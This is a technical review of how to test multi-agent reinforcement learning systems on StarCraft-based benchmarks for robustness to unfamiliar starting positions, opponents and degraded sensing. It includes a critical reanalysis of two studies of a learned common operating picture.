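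A tester should also check that the change took effect. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight reimplementation of the StarCraft benchmark, reports a case where changing the difficulty setting made no difference. Its developers doubted that the game's built-in AI, nominally set to "very difficult", was controlling the enemy at all. They fixed the random seed, had the friendly agents act at random, and ran through the difficulty levels on three maps. The enemy behaved identically each time, and the rewards agreed to at least ten decimal places. After also trying the game without the AI player, they concluded that the enemy's only order comes from a script in the map file, which tells it to attack towards a certain point. A test that used the difficulty setting to measure robustness to stronger opponents would therefore have shown no drop in performance, because the opponents were no stronger.

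### Hand-made laydowns

Yu and colleagues made three test laydowns by hand for each of three maps. On the Air-Ground Recon map, where the scout (the friendly aerial unit) and the enemy start together in a corner during training, the tests move these two units:

- Test 1 keeps the enemy at a corner and puts the scout at a random point in a circle near that corner.
- Test 2 keeps the scout and the enemy together but places the pair anywhere on the map.
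- Test 3 puts the scout in a circle in the middle of the map, far from the enemy.

In the training laydown, the enemy starts in a corner and the scout starts next to it, and a network could exploit either regularity. Test 2 moves the enemy out of the corner but keeps the scout beside it. Test 3 separates the scout from the enemy and, if the enemy still starts in a corner, preserves the first regularity. Comparing results on these two tests can therefore suggest which regularity a policy relied on. Test 1 leaves both nearly intact, and the win rate of Yu and colleagues' method fell by only about 2 points on it, compared with 27 to 29 points on Tests 2 and 3. No test combines an enemy away from the corners with a scout away from the enemy, which is probably the most realistic case.

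These laydowns are also a weak test of tracking. Yu and colleagues note that the enemy is mostly stationary except in Withdrawing Attack. When the enemy doesn't move, an agent that receives the true initial state can keep the enemy's position correct by leaving it unchanged.

In the TigerClaw scenario, Sur and colleagues changed where the friendly force starts between training and testing. In training, it starts at random places in a region from which it defends all the crossings. In one test this region is at the southern crossing, and in the other it is further north. They discuss the results under a heading about a change in the enemy laydown, but for this scenario they describe moving only the friendly force.

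Designers who build tests by hand know which regularity each test breaks, so a failure is easy to interpret. But the tests miss whatever the designers didn't think of. Two or three laydowns per map are also very few, and the same people usually design both the system and its tests.

### Random generation

A generator samples scenarios from set probabilities instead of taking them from a designer's list. Before each episode, SMACv2 randomly draws the unit types on each team and then the starting positions. In its "reflect" layouts, it scatters the friendly units over one half of the map and places the enemies at the mirror-image positions. In its "surround" layouts, the friendly units start in the centre and the enemies start along the four diagonals. SMACv2 has five team sizes for each of StarCraft's three races, for a total of 15 scenarios.

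This gives testers as many laydowns as they want, with too much variety for an open-loop policy to succeed. However, the generator has regularities that agents could exploit. In a reflect layout with equal teams, the enemy has the same unit types as the friendly side, at mirrored positions, so agents that share their positions could work out the whole enemy laydown before seeing any enemy. A picture trained this way might look very accurate before contact, and a test would not reveal that it relied on mirroring, because the training and test episodes come from the same generator. Nobody seems to have checked whether trained networks do this, but training on reflect layouts and testing on surround ones would be an easy way to find out. SMACv2 lets researchers define their own distributions, so they can also hold back certain unit mixes for the test.

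Ellis and colleagues' extended partial observability challenge seems especially relevant to a common operating picture. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. For every other agent, a random draw decides whether it can see that enemy for the rest of the episode. In the recommended setting, the draw always fails, so only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it. The simulator also hides which enemies an agent can attack, and an attack on an invalid target wastes the turn. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these tasks when every agent could see every enemy in range, but they struggled to reach even modest win rates in the recommended setting. Neither method lets its agents send messages, so the gap shows how much a shared picture could help.

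### New opponents and new partners

Deng, Yu and colleagues found that under the default script, enemy units march to the friendly starting point and get stuck if nothing provokes them there, so agents can hide first and then kill them one by one. In *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024), they replace this script with several others and pick one at random for each episode. To write these scripts, they use a language model to plan strategies for both sides, a second step to turn the plans into code, and a critic to suggest improvements after each simulated battle. They keep a script once the two sides' win rates have settled.

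In a small experiment, mixing enemy scripts made winning much harder. Ten marines faced eleven that attacked either the nearest unit or the weakest one. QMIX and MAPPO learned to beat each script almost perfectly within 2 million steps, but when the enemy picked one of the two at random, their win rates were 37% and 39%, respectively. The agents have to find out which script they are facing because the two call for opposite responses. A wounded marine should retreat from an enemy that targets the nearest unit, but should step forward as bait for one that targets the weakest.

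Deng and colleagues also ran what they call a black-box test. They trained four algorithms for 10 million steps against the default script and then tested them against the new mixture without further training. On 12 of 23 maps, none of the four won a single test episode. They also report results for training on the mixture itself, which serve as a retrained ceiling:

| Map and method | Trained on default script | Trained on mixture |
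|---|---|---|
| MMM, QMIX | 0% | 99% |
| 2m_vs_1z, QMIX | 0% | 0% |
| 3s_vs_5z, QMIX | 53% | 34% |
| 3s_vs_5z, QPLEX | 86% | 50% |
| 3s_vs_5z, MAPPO | 54% | 94% |

All figures are win rates against the mixture. On MMM, QMIX scored zero in the black-box test but could beat the new opponents after training against them, so the zero is a failure to generalise. On 2m_vs_1z, where two marines face one melee unit, no method won even after training on the mixture, so the zero there is not evidence for or against overfitting. On 3s_vs_5z (Withdrawing Attack), QMIX and QPLEX did better without training on the test condition. A retrained ceiling is therefore only a reference score, which another policy can exceed if retraining goes badly.

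Deng and colleagues say the results on this map are good because it is too hard to win by simple aggression. Agents have to learn to alternate between retreating and shooting, which also works against other scripts. They also say that black-box win rates rise with difficulty as three shooters face three, four and then five melee units. This is true for QPLEX and MAPPO, but QMIX peaks at four enemies and HAPPO falls from 37% to zero.

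The black-box test may also be confounded, because Deng and colleagues rewrote the simulator's code to allow two players, which changed the software as well as the enemy. Their results tables include no run of the old script in the new code, which would separate the two effects. Such a control would be worth having because the drop was large. QMIX won only 1% of black-box episodes in a symmetric battle of three marines against three.

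Trained teams can also serve as opponents. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) let both sides of a StarCraft battle learn at once, on two maps. *SLICR* (2026) freezes enemy teams trained with three algorithms and uses them as a pool of opponents. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the largest comparison, with eight algorithms in two modes. In paired mode, two teams learn while fighting each other. In mixed mode, one team learns against nine fixed opponents: a trained model for each algorithm, plus the built-in script. No algorithm dominated on all maps. The best, DOP, reached about 80% in mixed mode.

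These scores mostly measure learning rather than robustness, because the teams train against the opponents they face in evaluation. Li and colleagues ran one test that was closer to a held-out test, in which teams trained in each mode fought teams trained only against the built-in script. Both paired and mixed training gave higher win rates than training against the script, with paired training slightly ahead. However, the mixed-mode teams had trained against eight pre-trained models, which may have been the test opponents or closely related to them.

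Li and colleagues also conclude that the algorithms are extremely sensitive to force size, because even DOP, with five marines, almost always lost to COMA with six, though COMA was the weakest algorithm in the equal battles. These losses seem to come more from being outnumbered than from brittle policies, since both sides had trained in the unequal scenario and, as they say, nine marines cannot beat ten in this game. A tester who changes the size of a force needs to know whether any policy could win from the new position.

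Test scenarios can also change an agent's partners. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces one or two of the three agents in Withdrawing Attack with agents from separately trained teams. These teams are of five types, each trained with a different algorithm. Wang and colleagues' method earned higher returns than the baseline with partners of all five types. But the training and test partners come from the same distribution of types, so this only tests new partners of familiar types. Excluding one algorithm's teams from training would be a harder test.

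Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind released in 2021, has more than 80 scenarios. Each one combines a game with a background population of trained agents that the tested agents haven't encountered. Melting Pot revealed weaknesses in standard algorithms that weren't visible in their training scores.

Testing a policy with new opponents and partners shows whether it depends on them behaving in one particular way, which changing the laydown cannot show. The pool of opponents and partners limits this test. Eight algorithms that learn from the same reward may converge on similar tactics, and none of them searches for the tested system's weak points, as a human enemy would.

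### Automatic search for hard cases

A search program can look for those weak points directly. The best-known early example is POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which researchers at Uber AI Labs published in 2019. It keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with a two-legged walker that is learning to cross it. The program repeatedly alters the courses, keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and tries walkers on each other's courses. POET is a training method, but a tester can use the same loop on a frozen policy by altering only the scenarios.

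Searching for the lowest score has an obvious problem: the program will find scenarios that nobody could win. A successor called PAIRED (2020) instead looks for high regret, which is how much better another policy does in the same scenario. For a scenario $M'$,

$$\text{regret}(M') = J(\pi_{\text{ref}}; M') - J(\pi; M').$$

Suppose the tested policy wins 10% of episodes on one laydown, where a reference policy wins 15%, and 50% on another, where the reference wins 95%. The search should choose the second laydown, even though the tested policy wins more often there, because the regret (the gap between the two policies' win rates) is 45 points instead of 5. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) used regret this way to test TiZero, a strong football-playing system, and found many positions where it made poor tactical decisions.

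Search can find failures that no designer would think of and that random generation would take far too long to reach. But it can't measure how common they are. Forty losing laydowns out of 100 tried are much more alarming than forty out of 100,000. Search also misses any failure that the reference policy shares, because the regret there is zero.

### How a held-out test stops being held out

The simplest form of leakage is tuning on the test set. Suppose a team trains $k$ versions of a system that are equally good across scenarios in general, but whose win rates on one particular test laydown vary by chance with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the team keeps the version with the best test score, that score will on average be too high by

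$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i d_i\right] \approx c_k \times 8,$$

where $d_i$ is the chance deviation of version $i$. For normally distributed deviations, $c_k$ is about 1.16 for five versions and 1.87 for twenty, so the score is inflated by 9 or 15 points. Running more episodes doesn't help, because these are differences between networks.

Yu and colleagues describe their comparison of message sizes as reducing the size from 32, which suggests that they had already settled on 32. Using their test laydowns to choose the size would have been leakage. Sur and colleagues then used the same size, and they refer to earlier work for details of their test laydowns in Air-Ground Recon and Withdrawing Attack. There is no sign that they tuned the newer system to those tests, but they could already have known how an earlier version had done on them.

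Choosing test cases after seeing failures also biases the result. Suppose two systems each win on half of all laydowns, independently of one another. If a tester runs both on ten laydowns where the first system lost, the first scores 0 out of 10 and the second about 5, although they are equally good. Automatic search is especially prone to this bias because it finds the weak points of the system it searches against. For a fair comparison, testers have to search against each system separately or use laydowns chosen beforehand.

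A test can also become less reliable when a whole field uses it. Each group builds on the methods that scored well on a benchmark, so the benchmark gradually shapes the methods even if no single group cheats. Ellis and colleagues call this community-wide overfitting and recommend using several benchmarks. Sometimes a test is also used as a training environment. *MARPO* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates on SMAC-HARD as curves over training steps. This is a reasonable way to compare how fast algorithms learn, and Deng and colleagues also intended the benchmark for this use, but a high score after training on the benchmark is not evidence of how well a method handles unseen opponents.

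### Sequestered tests

One remedy is to have an independent evaluator keep the test scenarios secret. In SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA announced in 2019, some teams devised novelties in domains such as Monopoly and a Minecraft-like game, and other teams built agents without knowing which novelties they would face. A trial started with ordinary episodes, and at some point the rules or objects changed. Evaluators measured whether the agent detected the change and how well it performed afterwards.

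This prevents direct tuning and makes it hard to choose convenient test cases. It does not fully prevent reuse, because every score the evaluator returns reveals some information. A team that submits twenty versions and keeps the best one inflates its score by the same 15 points as in the example above, without ever seeing a scenario. The evaluator therefore has to limit the number of submissions and eventually replace the scenarios. Secrecy also doesn't make the scenarios more realistic. If the enemy never moves, the test doesn't measure tracking, even if the enemy's position is secret.

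### A worked design

Suppose a developer has trained a learned picture and a policy on the original Air-Ground Recon laydown, and an independent evaluator wants to test them. The evaluator could use eight conditions, with 20 fixed starting arrangements in each:

| Condition | Enemy starts | Scout starts | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In a corner | Beside the enemy | None |
| Moved pair | Anywhere | Beside the enemy | None |
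| Distant scout | In a corner | In the centre | None |
| Separate starts | Anywhere | Anywhere else | None |
| Short sight | As baseline | As baseline | 6 pixels, down from 9 |
| No GPS | As baseline | As baseline | Ground units lose GPS |
| Lost messages | As baseline | As baseline | Half of messages dropped |
| Moving enemy | As baseline | As baseline | Enemy flees from units it sees |

The separate starts fill the gap in Yu and colleagues' laydowns. Together with the first three conditions, they also allow a rough estimate of how the two regularities interact. The last four conditions reuse the baseline's starting arrangements, so differences in the laydown cannot explain a change in the score. That makes 160 scenarios with 80 distinct starting arrangements. The evaluator adds 40 new scenarios that each change at least two factors, and someone outside the development team writes the enemy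 script for half of them. The total is 200, though the right number depends on how much the results vary between arrangements.

The test scenarios leave out terrain, larger forces and unfamiliar teammates because a system like Sur and colleagues' cannot take them as input. The evaluator should list them as untested.

The developer keeps the training scenario and can make up other laydowns for practice, but has to declare any factor varied in training, because that factor is then no longer out-of-distribution. The evaluator holds the 200 scenarios and the enemy scripts, and writes down the conditions and the scoring rule before the first run. The developer can submit a frozen network at most twice, and each time the evaluator runs it and returns a single overall score. Afterwards, the evaluator publishes the detailed results and the scenarios, and draws new scenarios for the next system.

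Retraining takes the most computation. Getting a reference score for each of the seven changed conditions takes 21 training runs, with three random seeds per condition. Sur and colleagues use 20 million steps per run, so this adds up to 420 million simulation steps, compared with 60 million for three runs of the original system. An evaluator without enough computing power for this could retrain only for the conditions in which the win rate drops sharply, as long as they set the threshold for a sharp drop in advance.

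## Does a learned picture help when forces start in unfamiliar positions?

Two studies by SRI and the US Army Research Laboratory, Yu et al. (2023) and Sur et al. (2024), tested this. In both, agents trained with a common operating picture (COP) were much better than most alternatives at finding a hidden enemy from new starting positions. But in Withdrawing Attack, where three units retreat and shoot in turn, agents with no picture and no communication did better on average. The comparisons are also hard to interpret because only some of the methods have access to the enemy's starting position.

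In both studies, the researchers train each method on one laydown, then stop training and count how often it wins on that laydown and on two or three others.

### The 2023 results

Yu and colleagues ran 20,000 episodes per laydown on three maps: Air-Ground Recon, Withdrawing Attack, and a smaller scouting map, called Small Recon here. In Small Recon, one aerial unit and two ground units face four enemies. In the table, "raw shared" means QMIX agents that receive one another's unprocessed observations, and "true state" means QMIX agents that receive the ground truth at every step. All figures are win rates in percent.

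| Laydown | QMIX | Raw shared | True state | MASIA | TarMAC | NDQ | COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-Ground Recon, training | 62.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 88.9 | 98.0 |
| Test 1 | 60.4 | 73.8 | 94.2 | 68.9 | 78.3 | 68.5 | 95.6 |
| Test 2 | 37.9 | 35.2 | 55.8 | 36.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 68.6 |
| Test 3 | 27.8 | 43.2 | 60.2 | 16.5 | 18.6 | 0.3 | 71.4 |
| Small Recon, training | 50.6 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 82.8 | 76.3 | 79.9 | 87.6 |
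| Test 1 | 46.5 | 46.2 | 78.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 43.2 | 78.0 |
| Test 2 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 49.3 | 22.2 | 20.8 | 22.5 | 61.2 |
| Test 3 | 12.1 | 8.4 | 15.5 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 19.9 |
| Withdrawing Attack, training | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 94.6 | 94.3 | 99.7 |
| Test 1 | 63.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 12.9 |
| Test 2 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 74.8 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 80.5 | 96.0 |
| Test 3 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 51.2 | 19.4 | 80.5 |

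In Air-Ground Recon, the COP method still won about 70% of episodes on the two harder laydowns, more than any other method. The other results show that communication that helps agents in training can be worse than none when they start in unfamiliar positions. Three older communication methods, MASIA, TarMAC and NDQ, beat plain QMIX, whose agents don't communicate, by 24 to 28 points in training, but all three did worse than QMIX on Tests 2 and 3. NDQ's win rate fell from 88.9% to 0.3% on Test 3, where the scout starts far from the enemy.

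In Small Recon, the COP method led on two of the test laydowns and nearly tied with the true-state baseline on the other. These leads don't show that the method was robust, since its 19.9% on Test 3 was the best score of any method but still meant losing about four battles out of five.

The COP method has the highest win rate on only 5 of the 9 test laydowns in Yu and colleagues' tables, although they claim significantly higher win rates than the other methods on 8. It beats the three older communication methods on all 9, so the claim understates how often it beats those methods and overstates how often it beats the QMIX baselines.

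Withdrawing Attack provides three of the four exceptions. On its test laydowns, plain QMIX averaged 82% and the COP method 63%, mostly because of Test 1. The average returns on Test 1 show that the methods failed in different ways, since reward in this benchmark comes mainly from damaging and killing enemies. The agents with raw shared observations had an average return of 0.01, so they barely hurt the enemy. The agents with the true state apparently did a lot of damage, as their return of 18.1 was close to plain QMIX's 20.0, but they won only 16% of episodes compared with its 63%.

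### The 2024 results

Sur and colleagues replaced Small Recon with TigerClaw and ran 5,000 episodes per laydown. Their state baseline gets only the initial state. The last two rows of the table are averages calculated from the rows above.

| Laydown | QMIX | Raw shared | Initial state | MASIA | TarMAC | NDQ | COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing Attack, training | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
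| Test 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Test 2 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Test 3 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Air-Ground Recon, training | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Test 1 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Test 2 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Test 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
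| TigerClaw, training | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Test 1 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Test 2 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Average, all eleven | 0.690 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.441 | 0.645 | 0.574 | 0.837 |
| Average, eight tests only | 0.655 | 0.745 | 0.726 | 0.399 | 0.591 | 0.503 | 0.789 |

The headline result of Sur and colleagues is an average win rate of 0.837 for their COP method, with TarMAC second at 0.645. However, these averages include the three training laydowns, which don't test performance from unfamiliar positions, and TarMAC ranks second only among the methods that learn to communicate. On the eight test laydowns alone, the COP method averages 0.789 and raw shared observations average 0.745, so its lead over the strongest competitor is about 4 percentage points instead of 19.

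The evidence for the claim is strongest in TigerClaw, where the COP method had the highest win rate on both test laydowns, 0.91 and 0.86. It beat the agents that know the initial state by 2 points on one laydown and 7 on the other. But every method kept most of its training win rate. MASIA's did not fall and NDQ's fell by at most 4 points, so moving the friendly force seems to have been a mild change.

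In Air-Ground Recon, the COP method did much better than the other communication methods. Sur and colleagues point out that it was almost twice as effective as the next best one on Test 3 (0.78 compared with 0.41). But agents that were given the initial state and didn't communicate did even better on Tests 2 and 3.

The claim fails in Withdrawing Attack, where plain QMIX and raw shared observations both beat the COP method on all three test laydowns. TarMAC also beat it on Test 2, by 0.93 to 0.54. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that agents in this scenario mostly react to enemies already in view. A picture of the rest of the battlefield would then add little useful information while giving the policy more inputs that can take unfamiliar values.

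### Who knows where the enemy starts?

If the COP agents know the initial state, the fair comparison is with a baseline that knows it too. The 2024 results show how much this knowledge matters. These are the average win rates on the test laydowns:

| Scenario | QMIX | QMIX with initial state | COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing Attack | 0.843 | 0.520 | 0.697 |
| Air-Ground Recon | 0.380 | 0.857 | 0.817 |
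| TigerClaw | 0.785 | 0.840 | 0.885 |

In Air-Ground Recon, the COP method beats plain QMIX by 44 points, but adding only the initial state to QMIX improves it by 48. In Withdrawing Attack, adding the initial state makes QMIX much worse on new starting positions, perhaps because the agents learn to tie their manoeuvres to particular ones.

The COP agents of Yu and colleagues always have the initial state, but Sur and colleagues don't say whether the agents in their laydown tests had it. The agents in their comparison of communication rounds probably didn't. With only one round, the COP method won 33% of training episodes in Air-Ground Recon. Agents that knew the enemy's starting position should have needed few messages, since QMIX with the initial state won 99% without any. But the same system with three rounds scored 0.97, 0.93 and 0.87 on the three training laydowns, whereas the system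 in the laydown tests scored 0.99, 1.00 and 0.91. They seem to be different networks, and the initial state may be one of the differences.

Test 1 of Withdrawing Attack also hints that the 2024 COP method didn't have the initial state. The three systems known to have had the initial or current state, both state baselines and the 2023 COP method, won between 11% and 16% of episodes there, while the 2024 COP method won 78%. This evidence is weak because the win rate with raw shared observations also rose on this laydown, from 0% in the first study to 85% in the second, and the initial state cannot explain that rise.

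The conclusion about the 2024 study is much the same whether or not the COP agents had the initial state. If they had it, the fair comparison is with QMIX agents that also had it. The COP method leads by 6 points on average, but this is entirely due to Test 1 of Withdrawing Attack (0.78 compared with 0.11). On the other seven test laydowns, the baseline leads by 0.814 to 0.790. If the COP agents did not have the initial state, the fair comparison is with raw shared observations, where agents pass on everything they see. The COP method leads by 4 points, but this is entirely due to Test 3 of Air-Ground Recon, and without it this baseline leads by 0.816 to 0.790. Dropping the laydown where a method does best is unfair to that method, but the COP method's advantage is not yet well established, because removing a single laydown reverses it in either comparison.

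The 2023 study provides better evidence that the learned picture helps. The COP method did better than the true-state baseline on seven of the nine test laydowns, averaging 64.9% compared with 55.1%. No single laydown accounts for this lead, and extra information can't explain it, because the baseline always receives the current positions of all units and the COP agents don't. Yu and colleagues suggest that training the same internal vectors both to win and to predict the state makes them more useful to the policy.

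Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the learned picture, because the COP agents communicate and the baseline agents do not. Neither study includes the cleanest test, which would keep the network, the messages and the initial state the same and remove only the requirement to reconstruct the ground truth.

When Yu and colleagues switched off all messages during testing, the win rate on Test 2 of Withdrawing Attack dropped by about 20 points. In the scouting scenarios, where the enemy barely moves, performance without messages was sometimes worse but generally close. Much of the COP method's success there may therefore come from its agents using a correct report of the enemy's starting position, which is much easier than finding the enemy.

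### Why do the two studies disagree?

Sur and colleagues appear to have reused the six earlier test laydowns for Air-Ground Recon and Withdrawing Attack, but the same methods score very differently in the two studies. On Test 1 of Withdrawing Attack, TarMAC won 0% of episodes in 2023 and 62% in 2024. On Test 2, its win rate rose from 24% to 93%. On Test 3 of Air-Ground Recon, NDQ's win rate rose from 0.3% to 34%. Averaged over the six laydowns, the win rates of the two studies differ by 14 percentage points for plain QMIX, 20 for the COP method, 24 for NDQ and 27 for TarMAC.

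Sampling error can't explain such gaps, given thousands of episodes per laydown. Changes to the system may explain them for the COP method, but the gaps are also large for methods that nobody had redesigned. Sur and colleagues extended the simulator with capabilities for individual agents, such as GPS, and may have used different training settings or lengths. Two training runs of the same method may also end in different policies, as the work on underspecification would predict. Neither study compares repeated runs on the test laydowns, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

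A third research group, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), trained TarMAC on the Air-Ground Recon map in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They report a win rate of 22.5% on the ordinary training laydown, compared with 91% in 2023 and 62% in 2024. They trained for 2 million steps, a tenth as many as Sur and colleagues, which may explain much of the difference. A win rate therefore reflects the amount and style of training as well as the method.

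In Air-Ground Recon, the COP method's results are stable across the two studies (96%, 69% and 71% in the first, and 99%, 68% and 78% in the second), and in both it is well ahead of every method without access to the state on the two harder laydowns. In Withdrawing Attack, plain QMIX does better on average in both studies, but a lead of 4 or 6 points is small compared with the differences between the studies, and the ranking on individual laydowns may well change in a third study.

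### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

*TACTIC* (Yu, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), which continues the 2023 study's line of research under the same first author, trains the communication part of the system in advance, on recorded battles and without any reward. This part learns to turn an agent's observation and the messages the agent receives into a vector that matches the full state as seen from that agent's position. The paper tests the method with sight ranges that were not in training. Its battles are from SMACv2, which randomizes starting positions in both training and testing, so the results don't show how the method performs when positions come from a different distribution.

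Bae and colleagues instead have a language model write the communication protocol as code before the agents train. In Air-Ground Recon, the first version had the scout broadcast the enemy's position relative to itself. That wasn't enough, because the ground units did not always know where the scout was. The language model revised the code twice, using statistics on which parts of the state the agents could reconstruct. The final protocol includes a shared reference point centred on the scout and an identifier for each unit that an agent observes. The code therefore specifies the change of reference frame that the COP network has to learn from examples.

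Agents with this protocol won 96.2% of episodes. When the researchers replaced only the messages with TarMAC's, the win rate was 25.2%, about the same as for TarMAC itself. The content of the messages therefore explains most of the difference in win rate, at least with the short training time.

Bae and colleagues also switched the starting positions on a different map, where a group of exploding ground units has to reach an enemy and its medic at the same moment. The win rate was 75.2% in the original layout and 73.4% in the switched one. This small drop may not show that a trained policy is robust to the switch, because they say only that they carried the protocol over from the original layout. If they retrained the policy in the new layout, the result shows that the protocol is general, but not how a fixed policy would perform. They also tested only one such switch, and the difference in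 win rate is smaller than the spread between training runs.

Their SMACv2 results give a rough idea of how much a picture could add once training includes many starting positions. On three maps with five units per side, plain QMIX won 61.7%, 48.4% and 34.8% of episodes. Agents that also received the complete true state won 64.8%, 56.4% and 40.1%, only 3 to 8 percentage points more. The paper's own method did slightly better than these full-state agents, so their results are not a strict upper limit. Still, a perfect picture seems to help much less here than in Air-Ground Recon, where most units can't see the one enemy they have to find.

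How the agents receive the information also matters. In the same experiment, QMIX agents that sent one another all their raw observations won only 18.4%, 16.9% and 6.8%, far less than agents that sent nothing. Yang and colleagues found something similar with MAPPO on versions of SMACv2 that hide the enemies' types and health. Giving every agent the joint observations lowered the win rate on some maps. Simple networks that predict the global state brought no significant improvement on most maps, but their diffusion model did help. So a learned picture can filter information that would otherwise overwhelm the policy, but a weak predictor may not improve the policy at all.

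### How accurate is the picture itself?

A win rate doesn't measure how accurate the picture was. A commander using a COP needs to know how far the displayed unit positions are from the real ones, and the two studies provide much less evidence on this.

Sur and colleagues summarise their result as less than 5% error. The figure refers to the mean squared error (MSE) on scaled quantities, which is hard to interpret because squaring makes small numbers smaller. The root-mean-square error, which is in the same units as the quantity itself, is

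$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.224,$$

or about 22% of the scale. A root-mean-square error of 5% would require an MSE of 0.0025, which is 20 times lower. In their plots, the position error is below 0.05, but the health error is around 0.1, so it misses their own target of 0.05. It corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 32% of full health.

Yu and colleagues convert their errors into distances, describing an MSE of 0.05 as "roughly only 6 pixels" in a field of view of 9. This description is generous. If an enemy is 6 pixels from its displayed position, a unit that goes to that position has to search most of its field of view to find the enemy.

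Whether 0.05 is a good score also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Suppose a coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and a unit is equally likely to be anywhere along it. Always guessing the middle then gives an MSE of 1/12, or 0.083, so a score of 0.05 would be only moderately better. If the coordinate runs from −1 to 1, the same guess gives 0.33, and 0.05 would be much better. Reporting the error of a simple guess alongside the network's error would show how much the network improves on guessing.

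Averaging over units can hide the most important mistake. Air-Ground Recon has eleven friendly units and one enemy. If the MSE is 0.01 for each friendly unit and 0.49 for the enemy, the average is

$$\frac{11 \times 0.01 + 0.49}{12} = 0.05,$$

although the picture places the enemy wrong by 70% of the scale. These numbers are made up, but the problem is real because friendly units can report their own positions and the enemy cannot. Bae and colleagues use a better measure. They calculate the error for the enemy's position separately, along with how much it varies from agent to agent. After 2 million steps on the ordinary laydown, they found that agents could still be wrong about the enemy even when they received everyone's observations.

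Only the 2023 study reports picture errors for new starting positions. Yu and colleagues plot these errors and say they predict the win rate. They call the pictures highly accurate in training and on "the first two OOD maps", presumably Tests 1 and 2. Yet in Air-Ground Recon, the COP method's win rate on Test 2 was 29 points lower than in training and slightly lower than on Test 3. If the picture was accurate on Test 2, the policy must have failed for some other reason.

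Sur and colleagues say that they evaluate all their measures on both training and test scenarios, but they report only win rates for the test laydowns. Their reported picture errors come from training, with GPS switched off for all agents. The paper therefore doesn't show how accurate the pictures were on new laydowns in TigerClaw, where their method did best. They note that one TigerClaw picture shows friendly positions accurately, but not the positions of enemies that are out of sight. If that is typical, the policy's success there doesn't depend on knowing where the hidden enemies are, and a human who relied on the same picture to find them could be badly misled.

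## Does it help when sight, GPS or communications are degraded?

Sur and colleagues also tested their trained policies, without retraining, at shorter sight ranges and with no GPS. The COP method did well when they cut sight moderately, but mostly lost its lead when they cut it further. Their GPS test includes no other method for comparison. They also claim resilience to disrupted communications, but report no jamming test.

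### Shorter sight

These are the win rates of three of the methods:

| Scenario and sight range | QMIX | Raw shared | COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TigerClaw, 30 pixels (training) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 20 pixels | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 10 pixels | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Withdrawing Attack, 9 pixels (training) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6 pixels | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| 3 pixels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
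| Air-Ground Recon, 9 pixels (training) | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 6 pixels | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 3 pixels | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Sur and colleagues conclude that their method is the most robust in all three scenarios. Their results support this for the moderate cuts in TigerClaw and Withdrawing Attack, where the COP method has a clear lead. It doesn't lead in the other four test conditions. In TigerClaw at 10 pixels, the one-point difference between it and raw shared observations over 5,000 episodes could easily be chance. In Withdrawing Attack at 3 pixels, every method scores zero. In Air-Ground Recon, QMIX agents that know the initial state do better at both shorter ranges, winning 99% and 98%.

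In TigerClaw, both communicating methods still beat plain QMIX by more than 20 points when the sight radius is cut to 10 pixels, but sharing raw observations then helps as much as sharing a learned picture. This makes sense because messages can only convey what some agent has seen. An agent's field of view is a circle, so cutting its radius from 30 pixels to 20 leaves 44% of the area, and cutting it to 10 leaves 11%. With moderate cuts, some teammate may still see an enemy that others have lost, and the learned picture can store and share that sighting. With severe cuts, more enemies are out of every agent's sight, and no way of merging messages can recover them.

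Air-Ground Recon is a poor test of shorter sight because the scout starts beside the enemy in the training laydown, so it should see the enemy even with a sight range of 3 pixels. Plain QMIX loses only 4 points there.

In Withdrawing Attack, the win rate with raw sharing fell from 99% to 11%, which is harder to explain. Agents that shared nothing still won 79% of the time, so sharing observations did more harm than good, perhaps because the policy relied on entries that were now empty. Sur and colleagues didn't include TarMAC, NDQ or MASIA in this test, so it doesn't show how a learned picture compares with other learned messages when agents can't see far.

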